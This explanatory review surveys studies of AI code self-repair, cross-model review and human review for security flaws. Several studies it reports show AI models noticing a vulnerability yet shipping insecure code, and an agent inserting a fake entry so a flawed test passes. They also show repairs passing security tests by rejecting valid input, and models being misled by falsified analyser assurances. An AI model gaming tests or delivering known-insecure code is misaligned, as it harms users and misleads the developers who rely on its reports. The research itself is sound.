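Repairs usually make code safer if the code has flaws and the agent learns of them from a reliable outside source. An agent that relies on its own criticism fixes fewer flaws, and one that keeps rewriting sound code can add new ones.

Self-repair is a loop in which a model writes code, reviews it, rewrites it and checks the result. Each step can fail. The model may miss a flaw, fix only part of it, or break something else in the rewrite. It may then repeat its original mistake in the final check.

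Whether the repair loop helps depends partly on how many of the changes were vulnerable at the start. Take the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them vulnerable, and a reviewer with a 20% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Suppose the agent repairs 80% of the real flaws it finds and adds a vulnerability to 5% of the safe changes it rewrites because of false alarms. It removes 64 vulnerable changes and creates 4 or 5, so about 40 remain. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes had been vulnerable, the same agent would have removed about 6 and created about 5, so the total would have barely fallen, from 10 to about 9.

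Early research found that the weakest step in self-repair was explaining what was wrong with the code. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson and colleagues had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair their own failed answers to programming problems. The gains were often modest once the researchers accounted for the extra model calls. Repair worked much better when a stronger model or a person explained the error. However, these were ordinary bugs that failing tests had already exposed, and a vulnerability often doesn't cause any test to fail.

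### Flaws that an agent notices but doesn't fix

More recent models often detect a flaw in their code but leave it in. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two openly available reasoning models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on tasks for which each had written working but insecure code at least once in five attempts. Without help, fewer than 15% of their programs were both secure and working. Telling the models to re-read their drafts and fix any weaknesses raised this to 55–66%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

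The researchers then read the model's reasoning for the 187 programs that still worked but were insecure. In 72% of them, the model had identified the potential vulnerability but delivered insecure code anyway. Sometimes it argued that nobody had asked for the protection, or that another part of the system would provide it. Other times it fixed only part of the problem. For example, one program had to stop visitors from making the server contact private network addresses. The model blocked those addresses but still let the server follow redirects, which can lead to them.

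The 72% covers only the programs where self-review failed, so it isn't a detection rate. It does mean a developer can't assume a flaw is gone just because the agent mentioned it.

Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, tested repair separately from detection. They ran the static analyser CodeQL on Python programs from eight older models, and gave each finding and its location to the model that had written the code. On average, one repair attempt removed between a fifth and a third of the flaws the tasks were designed to provoke. GPT-4o did better, removing about a third on one benchmark and just over half on the other two. The models didn't have to find the flaws themselves, so most of those that remained were failures of repair.

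### Ten rounds of rewriting

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) present the best-known evidence that repeated rewriting harms security. They started with ten C and Java programs in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rewrote each program ten times under each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for speed, new features, better security or just "improvement". Nobody corrected the code between rounds. Static analysis and manual review found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three.

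Prompts for better security introduced the fewest vulnerabilities, 38 of the 387, compared with 158 for new features. When asked to improve security, GPT-4o introduced flaws by replacing standard cryptographic functions with its own versions, adding unnecessary layers of encryption and using outdated ciphers. Only 27% of the security rounds left the code with fewer problems, mostly in the first three rounds.

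The experiment shows that an agent with no good reason to stop can damage sound code, but it is a poor test of whether repair works on flawed code, because the programs had no known flaws to repair. When asked for better security, the agent would often have done best to change nothing. The study's headline figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is also hard to interpret, since there were none at the start to take a percentage of. New features usually mean more code, so some of the increase might have happened with human programmers too.

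Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. They used 24 Python and Java programs and four kinds of request, for a total of 96 chains of ten rewrites. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, the static analyser Semgrep reported more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. The figure was 28.6% for chains that asked for better security.

These rates count the chains that got worse without subtracting those that got better. The researchers also tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, this time counting only serious findings. Between 4.2% and 10.5% of the chains got worse, but the average number of findings per program changed little. It rose by 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano, fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed almost the same for Claude.

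Chen and colleagues then tried several ways of protecting GPT-5-Nano's code between rounds. They used Semgrep to count the vulnerabilities it could detect. Separately, they had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether the code had become less secure in ways Semgrep might miss, such as a deleted permission check.

| Protection between rounds | Chains that got worse, by Semgrep's count | Chains that got worse, in Claude's judgement |
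|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject changes that fail tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject changes that add Semgrep findings | 0% | 20.8% |
| Reject changes for either reason | 0% | 12.5% |
| As above, and also protect existing security checks | 0% | 2.1% |

Self-criticism made almost no difference on either measure. Rejecting every change that added a Semgrep finding guaranteed a perfect score from Semgrep, but it couldn't prevent damage that Semgrep doesn't detect. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that validated user input. The program still used parameterised queries, so Semgrep reported nothing. Those queries would also have stopped an SQL injection, so it is debatable whether the program had become vulnerable. In a clearer example, the model was asked for an administrator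 shortcut and added a route that skipped the permission checks.

The researchers conclude that using Semgrep as a gate makes hidden damage worse, perhaps because a clean scan leads the model to make larger rewrites. The evidence is weak. The rise from 12.5% to 20.8% (12 to 20 of 96 chains) could easily be chance, and the total amount of rewriting was almost the same with and without the gate. It is safer to conclude that the gate eliminated Semgrep's findings without reducing the problems Claude saw.

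The last row of the table shows the researchers' own system, which identifies existing protections, such as validation functions and permission checks, and rejects changes that remove them. It was by far the most effective method, but in a related test it completed only 77% of the requested changes.

Repair looks better when the code starts out flawed and the feedback is specific. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied Terraform files, which describe the servers, storage and networks that a cloud provider should set up. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote a file, the static checker Checkov listed the security checks the file failed, and the model revised it up to five times. The average share of checks passed rose from 73% for first drafts to 83% after three rounds, then levelled off. Files that passed every check dropped out, so the later averages cover harder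 cases and may understate the improvement.

Some repairs also broke checks that had been passing. This happened at least once in 13.8% of the 5,968 runs when partial losses are included. One check can cover several parts of a file, so a partial loss occurs if, for example, two storage buckets pass an encryption check before a repair and only one passes afterwards. Agyekum and Santos use a stricter count for their main result, 3.3%, which includes only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. However, a single unencrypted bucket can matter a great deal, so the true rate of security loss is probably somewhere in between.

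Rounds that broke a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. Usually, the model had reorganised the file when it only needed to edit the failing part. More than a third of the broken checks passed again in a later round, but 28.5% of all runs had at least one check that switched back and forth between passing and failing. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds, which captured nearly all the improvement. Checkov supplied both the feedback and the score, so the study can't show whether the repairs damaged anything that Checkov doesn't examine.

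### Feedback from the model and from outside

After CodeQL found a flaw, Yan and colleagues gave the model one of three kinds of feedback: CodeQL's short message, GPT-4o's explanation of that message, or the model's own explanation. The table shows how much each kind reduced the share of programs with the flaw the task was designed to provoke, averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Share before repair | CodeQL's message | GPT-4o's explanation | Model's own explanation |
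|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 8.5% | −1.7 points | −2.9 points | −1.6 points |
| SecurityEval | 20.7% | −4.7 points | −5.8 points | −2.0 points |
| CyberSecEval | 17.6% | −5.5 points | −4.2 points | −4.9 points |

On average, the models' own explanations never helped more than the message they explained. On SecurityEval, code from three of the weaker models ended up with more of the target flaws than before. As expected, GPT-4o did about as well with its own explanations as when it played the expert. This fits Olausson and colleagues' finding that repair depends on the quality of the criticism. But a longer explanation isn't always better. On CyberSecEval, where programs tended to have more flaws at once, some weaker models did much better with CodeQL's short message than with GPT-4o's list of instructions.

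The same study also had each model list five vulnerabilities the task might lead to before writing any code, then write the program using the list. GPT-4o's rate of target flaws fell from 15.0% to 2.6% on SecCodePLT and roughly halved on the other two benchmarks. Repairing the code afterwards with CodeQL's message left the SecCodePLT rate at 9.7%. A strong model may therefore gain more by thinking about security before it writes than by reviewing the result. Weaker models often named the wrong flaw or described the right one inaccurately, and GPT-3.5-turbo's rate on SecurityEval rose from 12.4% to 22.3%. All these rates are based on CodeQL's counts.

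The strongest results for outside feedback come from SecReason, built by Han and colleagues. A reasoning model usually drafts its code well before it gives its final answer. SecReason scans the draft with Semgrep, a static analyser, as the model writes it. When a rule matches, SecReason interrupts the model, inserts a warning that names the flaw and suggests a fix, and lets the model continue. The researchers tested the final programs with functional tests and simulated attacks, which is stronger evidence than counting the flaws a static analyser reports.

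On the tasks where the models had failed before, the share of secure and working programs rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. Sending the same warnings after the model had finished worked nearly as well (67.2% to 96.1%) but used more computation. Both methods worked better than telling the model to re-read its draft.

These results depend on unusually good warnings. An AI agent had written the detection rules by studying the two models' programs for the same tasks, and the rules caught 99.7% of the insecure programs in the study. When the researchers wrote rules from a random half of the tasks, the rules caught 97.0% of the insecure programs in that half but only 7.0% in the other half. A team's new code would be like the second half, because the rules would not have been written from it.

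With Semgrep's standard rules, only 27.7% of Qwen's programs and 23.2% of Gemma's were secure and working, compared with roughly 60% when the models were told to re-read their own drafts. Most of the insecure programs never triggered a warning, which fits the earlier evidence that static analysers miss most vulnerabilities. So these models were good at repairing a flaw once a warning described it, but a standard analyser flagged too few flaws. Removing the suggested fix from the warnings also lowered the success rate under the specially written rules, from 80.5% to 60.3% for Qwen and from 88.3% to 62.4% for Gemma.

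### Passing a security test by doing less

A repair can pass security tests by rejecting input that the program should accept. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) gives an example. One task was to store values such as a visitor's preferred languages in a web response. An attacker could put a line break in the value and add their own instructions. One program prevented this by accepting only a single language code, but the task also allowed lists of languages, so the program passed the security test and failed the functional one.

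The same trade-off appears with a current coding agent. Al Mamun and Uddin ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. When they asked it to make sure the code worked, 94.2% of the programs worked and 87.1% were secure. When they also asked for security, 88.8% worked but 91.2% were secure. The share that both worked and were secure rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%, a smaller gain than in security alone.

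SecGent tries to keep code both functional and secure by testing it. Before any code exists, a testing agent reads the task and a list of relevant weaknesses, then writes a functional test and a security test. A coding agent writes the program without seeing the tests. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the error and attempts a repair. SecGent keeps the repaired version only if it passes at least one test that the old version failed and still passes every test that the old version passed.

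SecGent kept 291 repairs across five models. According to the benchmark's separate tests, 71 of these made a broken or insecure program secure and working, and 11 did the reverse. The gains were mostly in function, since 66 of the 71 hadn't worked before. Only 10 repairs made a program secure without also making it work. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the repair step raised the share of secure and working programs from 89.4% to 92.1%. This gain is useful, but it is mainly evidence that running tests helps an agent fix broken code.

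The 11 failures show how a wrong test can make code worse. One task asked for a list of a folder's contents. The original program was correct, but the generated test also expected the folder's own name in the list, so the coding agent added a fake entry for it and the test passed. A security test can likewise lead the agent to break code, and then pass the result, if the model that wrote the test misunderstood the attack. In five of the failures, the security test rewarded unsafe behaviour.

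### When an agent trusts the tool

A static analyser's output can also mislead the model that reads it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a vulnerability and one with the fix. Some versions of the prompt included notes from an analyser about which safety checks the code contained. They falsified some of these notes to claim either that a missing check was present or that an existing check was missing. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven configurations of models from four vendors.

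True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models tended to verify claims that the code was dangerous but accept claims that it was safe. The opposite would be safer in a self-audit, because a false assurance can let a vulnerability through, while a false alarm usually only wastes time.

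False alarms do more harm when the agent's job is to fix the code. Han and colleagues took 15 tasks that the models had always solved securely and deliberately made the rules raise false alarms. When a warning arrived after the program was finished, with an instruction to fix the problem, the models accepted it in 75% of the cases the researchers examined. The share of broken programs rose from 0% to 10.7% for Gemma and from 5.3% to 14.7% for Qwen, though almost none of the programs became insecure. When the same false warnings arrived during the models' reasoning, the models explicitly rejected 45% of them and broke fewer programs. The two studies are compatible if models check an alarm when asked for a verdict but tend to accept it when asked for a fix.

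Telling a model to be sceptical of the analyser doesn't reliably solve the problem. Liu and Gao's best instruction worked on their first set of functions but failed on new ones. A better method was to check each of the analyser's claims against the code in a separate model call, then show the auditing model which claims were false. On 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy when the notes contained false assurances, and did no harm when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

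## Does a different model review better than the author?

Using a different model usually helps only if that model is better at reviewing code. Results tend to improve when a strong model checks a weaker model's code, and they can get worse when the weaker model checks the stronger one's. There is less evidence that a reviewer helps just because it is a different model. Most of the experiments measured ordinary errors, not vulnerabilities.

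An outside model could review code better than the model that wrote it, either because it is more independent or because it is more capable. It took no part in the conversation that produced the code, and its training may have left it with different blind spots. It may also be better at finding flaws in anyone's code. If independence matters most, a slightly weaker reviewer from another company could be worth having, but if capability matters most, a team should use the best reviewer available, even if that model also wrote the code. An experiment with one writer and one outside reviewer can't separate these explanations, because the two models differ in both respects.

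### Ten kinds of review

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared ten kinds of review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each piece, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a missing feature. Each kind of review covered every piece three times, for a total of 900 reviews.

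Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found (one minus the miss rate). Precision is the share of its warnings that matched a planted error. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A reviewer that finds three of five errors and also raises seven false warnings has a recall of 60%, a precision of 30% and an F1 of 40%.

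The table shows six of the ten kinds. In these, reviewers in a new conversation saw only the piece, not the request that led to it.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, asked again in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude, new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
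| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Moving Claude's review to a new conversation made no significant difference (28.6% versus 27.1%). The gap was also much smaller than the variation between the three rounds of fresh-session reviews, which scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7%. This is only weak evidence against self-attribution bias, because the errors were planted in separate sessions, so the model was not judging its own mistakes. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but not significantly higher than Claude's fresh-session review. Only asking Claude to look again in the same conversation did significantly worse.

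The benefit of using a different model was clearer when two reviews were combined. In the first round, one fresh-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and one review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) that two fresh-session reviews by Claude found. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently, the mixed pair would have found about 64%, so the two models tended to miss some of the same errors.

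However, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as Claude found in two attempts, so the mixed pair may have done better because it included a stronger reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, using the 29 pieces for which every review had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference was not significant, as the 95% confidence interval for the mixed pair's advantage ran from -2 to 10 percentage points.

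The advantage of the outside model also came mainly from the tutorials, not the code. On the ten programs, Claude's fresh-session reviews had an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4's reviews with the same prompt had 29.8%. On the tutorials, Claude had 24.5% and GPT-5.4 had 40.7%. Song suggests that the writer's model may share an understanding of the code that an outside model lacks. With only ten pieces in each category, these differences could easily be chance. By a rough keyword count, 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge, and most of these claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist.

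There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the exact figures. Only a third of the errors were in code, and few were security flaws. An automatic matcher decided which warnings were correct, partly by looking for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first round were in English. The matcher may have given Claude too little credit for these, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. Claude's 360 reviews also have no raw output, only files that another Claude session wrote up. Song excluded one round of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

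### Swapping writer and reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems, and each then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer read the problem and the draft and returned a final program, but could not run any code. Hidden tests determined whether the final program was correct.

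In the table, a draft counts as fixed if it failed before the review and passed afterwards, and as broken if it passed before and failed afterwards.

| Writer, and share of drafts that passed | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5, 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

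GPT-5.5's drafts improved significantly whichever model reviewed them. Claude's drafts did not improve when Claude reviewed them and got significantly worse when GPT-5.5 did. No combination of author and reviewer beat Claude working alone.

Claude and GPT-5.5 each reviewed 232 drafts, half their own and half the other's, which helps separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from that of its independence. After Claude's reviews, 210 programs passed, compared with 194 after GPT-5.5's. After self-reviews, 204 passed, compared with 200 after cross-model reviews. The choice of reviewing model therefore mattered more than whether that model had written the draft.

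This favours capability as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out some benefit from independence. Only 10 of Claude's drafts had failed, so an outside reviewer had little to fix. Cross-model reviews fixed slightly more drafts than self-reviews (29 versus 24), but lost that advantage by breaking twice as many (18 versus 9). An outside reviewer that only reported problems and left the rewriting to someone else might have outperformed self-review. Xiang and colleagues say that their design can't fully separate the effect of the models' order from the difference in their ability.

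Some of the improvement may also have had little to do with finding bugs. In at least one case, GPT-5.5's solution had failed only because of formatting marks around the code, and Claude fixed it by removing them. The tests also measured correctness rather than security.

### Reviewers that break working code

GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, or 12%. One of them found the median of a moving window of numbers by keeping them in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a different data structure, and the program failed. Xiang and colleagues read a selection of cases and thought that the reviewer usually made one small correction when it helped, and tended to discard a sound approach and start again when it did harm. They did not count how often each happened.

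Their instructions probably made this worse, because every reviewer had to return a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested a prompt that required a verdict first, then an explanation and a fix. Six models from six companies reviewed short Python and Java programs from existing benchmarks and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. When they rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Some of their fixes to correct programs introduced failures, but they had fewer chances to do so because they rejected few correct programs.

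The 5.9% depends on careful checking of the benchmark. Under the original study's scoring, the same reviewers appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs, but many of those programs had real defects that the benchmark's tests had missed. A reviewer that seems too strict may therefore be right more often than its score suggests, and some of the other false-alarm rates for code review could be too high for the same reason.

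### Trying to isolate independence

The best evidence that independent reviewers do better comes from tasks other than code. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had openly available models answer maths problems, logic puzzles and factual questions, then judge each other's answers. They measured a reviewer's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a writer is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. This is roughly how much accuracy would improve if the writer had to try again until the reviewer accepted an answer.

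Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own answers, larger when they reviewed answers from another model in the same family, and generally largest when the answers came from a different family. More accurate models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Reviewer ability can't explain these differences, since the same models did the reviewing in each case. Reviewers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

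But the writers differed between the three settings, so some of what looks like independence could be a difference in the writers' capability. When a strong model reviews other families, most of the answers come from weaker models, which have more room to improve and make errors that are easier to spot. Strong models may also write similar solutions mainly because they are usually right.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models also gain little from self-review because they already check their work while writing, so a separate review may repeat those checks. Models from the Qwen3 family used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. Xiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Claude's unchanged score, pointing out that Claude took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write each draft.

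Dong also had Claude Haiku 4.5 review the same faulty programs as GPT-5.6 Terra, all of which Haiku had written. Over eight reviews, Haiku flagged about 17% of them, compared with Terra's 30%. However, Dong's system ran Haiku at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so its eight reviews were almost identical. In a single review, Haiku flagged more than Terra, about 15% to 11%. Terra's lead after eight reviews may have come from the variety of its attempts rather than from being a different model.

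The ranking also depended on which warnings Dong counted. When Dong counted only problems the reviewer considered serious enough to block the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code, flagged 4 of the 110 faulty programs (4%), and Terra flagged 33 (30%). When Dong counted every problem the reviewers mentioned, Sonnet flagged 59% of the faulty programs and Terra 35%, with false-alarm rates of 34% and 19%. Sonnet had reported problems in many of the faulty programs but rated them as minor. A team that compares two reviewers at their default settings may be measuring how readily they block code more than how well they find flaws.

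The outside model had a clearer advantage on scientific code. Over eight reviews, Terra flagged 73% of Haiku's faulty code and 36% of its correct code, while Haiku flagged 26% and 18%, respectively. Haiku's verdicts barely distinguished faulty code from correct code, which a difference in strictness alone can't explain. But Haiku is a small model and might have done just as badly on another writer's code, which Dong did not test.

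### The same model, trained to review

OpenAI's automatic code reviewer falls somewhere between a self-audit and an outside review. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the reviewer and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, share an underlying model that OpenAI also trained specifically for code review. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

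The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to code changes, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is about as effective on code from its own model as on code written by people. The figures support this only weakly, because they don't include the flaws the reviewer missed, and people may respond differently to comments on code they didn't write.

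A second test suggests the opposite. OpenAI collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured what share of them GPT-5.1-Codex also found. It consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less time to reason. This could be because the reviewer and author share a blind spot, or because the problems in Codex's code happened to be harder, which is closer to the explanation OpenAI suggests. Running an outside model on the same two sets would help distinguish these explanations, but Trębacz and colleagues report no such comparison.

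OpenAI deliberately let its reviewer miss somewhat more problems in order to raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. That is probably the right choice for a tool that comments on more than 100,000 pull requests a day. But it makes a clean result weaker evidence than the same model could provide with stricter instructions, and OpenAI warns teams not to treat a clean result as a guarantee.

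### Trials on security flaws

None of these studies compared an author with an outside reviewer on vulnerabilities that the author had written. A related paper, *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten ways of using models to write, check and repair code. Combining several models with the static analyser CodeQL improved security by up to 47.3% over a single model, while combining models without CodeQL improved it by at most 22.3%. But the study left out the case where one model repeatedly refines its own code, so it can't show whether a different model would do better. The final code was also judged mainly with CodeQL, which favours the methods that had already used it to filter out flaws. All the models are old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

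Other studies compare models as security reviewers regardless of who wrote the code. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not yet public. Together, the combinations found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities. The most successful model, GLM-5.3, found 160 (60%) in its two runs, and other models found the 105 it missed. Of the 265 vulnerabilities, 38 were each found by only one model.

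This is good evidence that a single model's review is incomplete, but it doesn't measure the value of a different model very precisely, because the other 23 combinations had 46 runs between them and more runs of GLM-5.3 would also have found more vulnerabilities. For most models, a second run found vulnerabilities that the first missed.

The results also suggest that the most capable model may not find the most vulnerabilities. Qwen 3.8, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters, found an average of 96 confirmed vulnerabilities per run, compared with 86.5 for the much more expensive GPT-5.5. The share of reports that didn't hold up was similar, at 8.8% for Qwen 3.8 and 6.5% for GPT-5.5. A model's reputation as a programmer may therefore be a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities it will find, and a team would do better to test candidate reviewers on code like its own.

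Even a large group of models can miss the same flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), agents based on eight models from several companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, reviewed 265 code changes that each introduced a vulnerability. At least one agent found the vulnerability in 242 of them (91.3%), and every agent missed it in the other 23. A team would have to run all the agents and deal with all their false alarms to get that coverage.

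An outside model might be more useful for checking the author's findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model re-examine its own reports in a separate session and discard any that seemed wrong. The models discarded 1,232 reports, and a later review judged 680 of these correct. Many of the 680 duplicated findings the model had kept, so the loss was about one in ten of the distinct vulnerabilities and bugs that the models had correctly identified. A model that audits its own code this way can therefore find a real vulnerability and still leave it out of the final report.

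## How do human reviewers compare?

Human reviewers miss many vulnerabilities too. In two experiments with almost 300 participants, most of them software practitioners, the share who found a planted flaw in a short piece of code ranged from 3% to 65% when they weren't told to look for security problems. Telling them to look for such problems helped, but between 19% and 68% missed the flaw even then. A person can still catch things that a self-audit misses if they look carefully and don't simply follow the agent's account of its own work.

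### Experiments with planted flaws

OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for web developers, considers secure code review probably the most effective way to find security bugs early, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). But in an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, a trade-off that AI reviewers face as well.

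Later experiments measured how much detection depends on what reviewers are looking for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. One version contained an SQL injection vulnerability. The other accepted a number without checking it, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. The participants didn't know the study was about security. After the first review, the researchers warned them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

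In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people to review a 160-line code change for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It hashed passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly, and it wrote the user's password and email address to a log file when a database query failed. Some participants received no special instructions, while others learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security.

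| Planted flaw | Found it without a security prompt | Found it with a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Weak password hash | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Password in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

In the first two rows, the last column adds the people who found the flaw on their second look, but in the other two rows it describes a separate group.

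In the 2022 study, the detection rate was 12% for unprompted reviewers and 54% for prompted ones, pooling both flaws and all the prompted groups. That is an increase to about four and a half times the unprompted rate. The study's figure of eight times is a ratio of odds. Two of the prompted groups also had a security checklist, one with 22 items and one with seven chosen to fit the change, but neither did significantly better than the group that had only the instruction.

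Many participants who missed a flaw explained that they had been checking readability or correctness. Similarly, a model can write a flaw that it recognises when asked for a security review. Ordinary reviews seldom focus on security. Only about 1% of review comments in the browser project Chromium concern potential security flaws, according to research that Braz and colleagues cite in the 2021 paper. Reviewers also missed flaws for other reasons. Some didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and eight of those who missed the unchecked number even after the warning mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

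These volunteers were reviewing unfamiliar code for a $5 donation to charity, so a team's own reviewers might do better, and specialists probably would. When Braz and colleagues showed the user registration code to two security engineers before the 2022 experiment, both found both flaws. But every participant in the two experiments saw vulnerable code, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. They also don't show whether people are better or worse than the models that recognised 79% of their own flaws, because the code and the flaws were different.

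### What Atlassian's percentages measure

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a year at the software company Atlassian in which an AI reviewer based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet posted more than 54,000 comments across over 1,900 code repositories. In one week of July 2025, 38.70% of the AI's comments led to a change in the code, compared with 44.45% of comments by human reviewers.

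These results cover review comments of every kind, so they don't measure security review specifically. Atlassian's related paper, *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025), sorts comments into readability, bugs, maintainability, design and no issue, with no separate category for security.

The rates also don't show what share of vulnerabilities a reviewer detects. A reviewer whose only comment is about a misspelt variable name scores 100% if the author corrects it, even if the reviewer missed an SQL injection in the same change. The comparison also favours the AI somewhat, because Atlassian filtered the AI's comments, but not people's, with a second model trained on which earlier comments had led to changes.

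A security comment may count as resolved while the vulnerability is still in the code. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and confirming that the problem was fixed. Companies usually report one of the first two. At Beko, for example, developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but that figure alone doesn't show how many problems they fixed.

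Atlassian's researchers also ran the AI on 2,068 past code changes that people had already commented on. Before filtering, only about 13% of the AI's comments matched a human comment in both place and meaning. People and the AI mostly raised different points, so there is reason to use both, although the figure doesn't measure whose points mattered more.

### Agent-written changes in public projects

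*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests by coding agents and found that 38.9% contained at least one "security smell", a pattern that suggests a risk whether or not an attacker could use it. The study covered only lines added to sensitive files, such as build settings, shell scripts and descriptions of cloud infrastructure, so the figure doesn't include flaws in ordinary program code. Two models searched for the smells. Checked against human judgements of 376 changes, the models were right in about 91% of their flags and caught about 78% of the smells.

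Most of the smells (82.3%) concerned the software supply chain. A typical example is a build file that installs the newest version of a component instead of a fixed one, so anyone who takes over the component can put malicious code into the next build. Agents may be no worse than people in this respect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and by people, and found no class of weakness that was significantly more common among the agents' pull requests. Hard-coded credentials (passwords or access keys written directly into the code) were significantly less common in the agents' code.

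Credentials made up nearly all the critical smells in the study of 4,022 pull requests, and 74 of the credentials were genuine. People working alongside the agents had added about 50, and the agents the other 24. Reviewers and automated checks failed to flag 60 of the 74 (81.1%) before the code was merged. On a poster about the study, Sakib and colleagues list the warnings for the other 14 under automated tools, which suggests that none came from a human reviewer.

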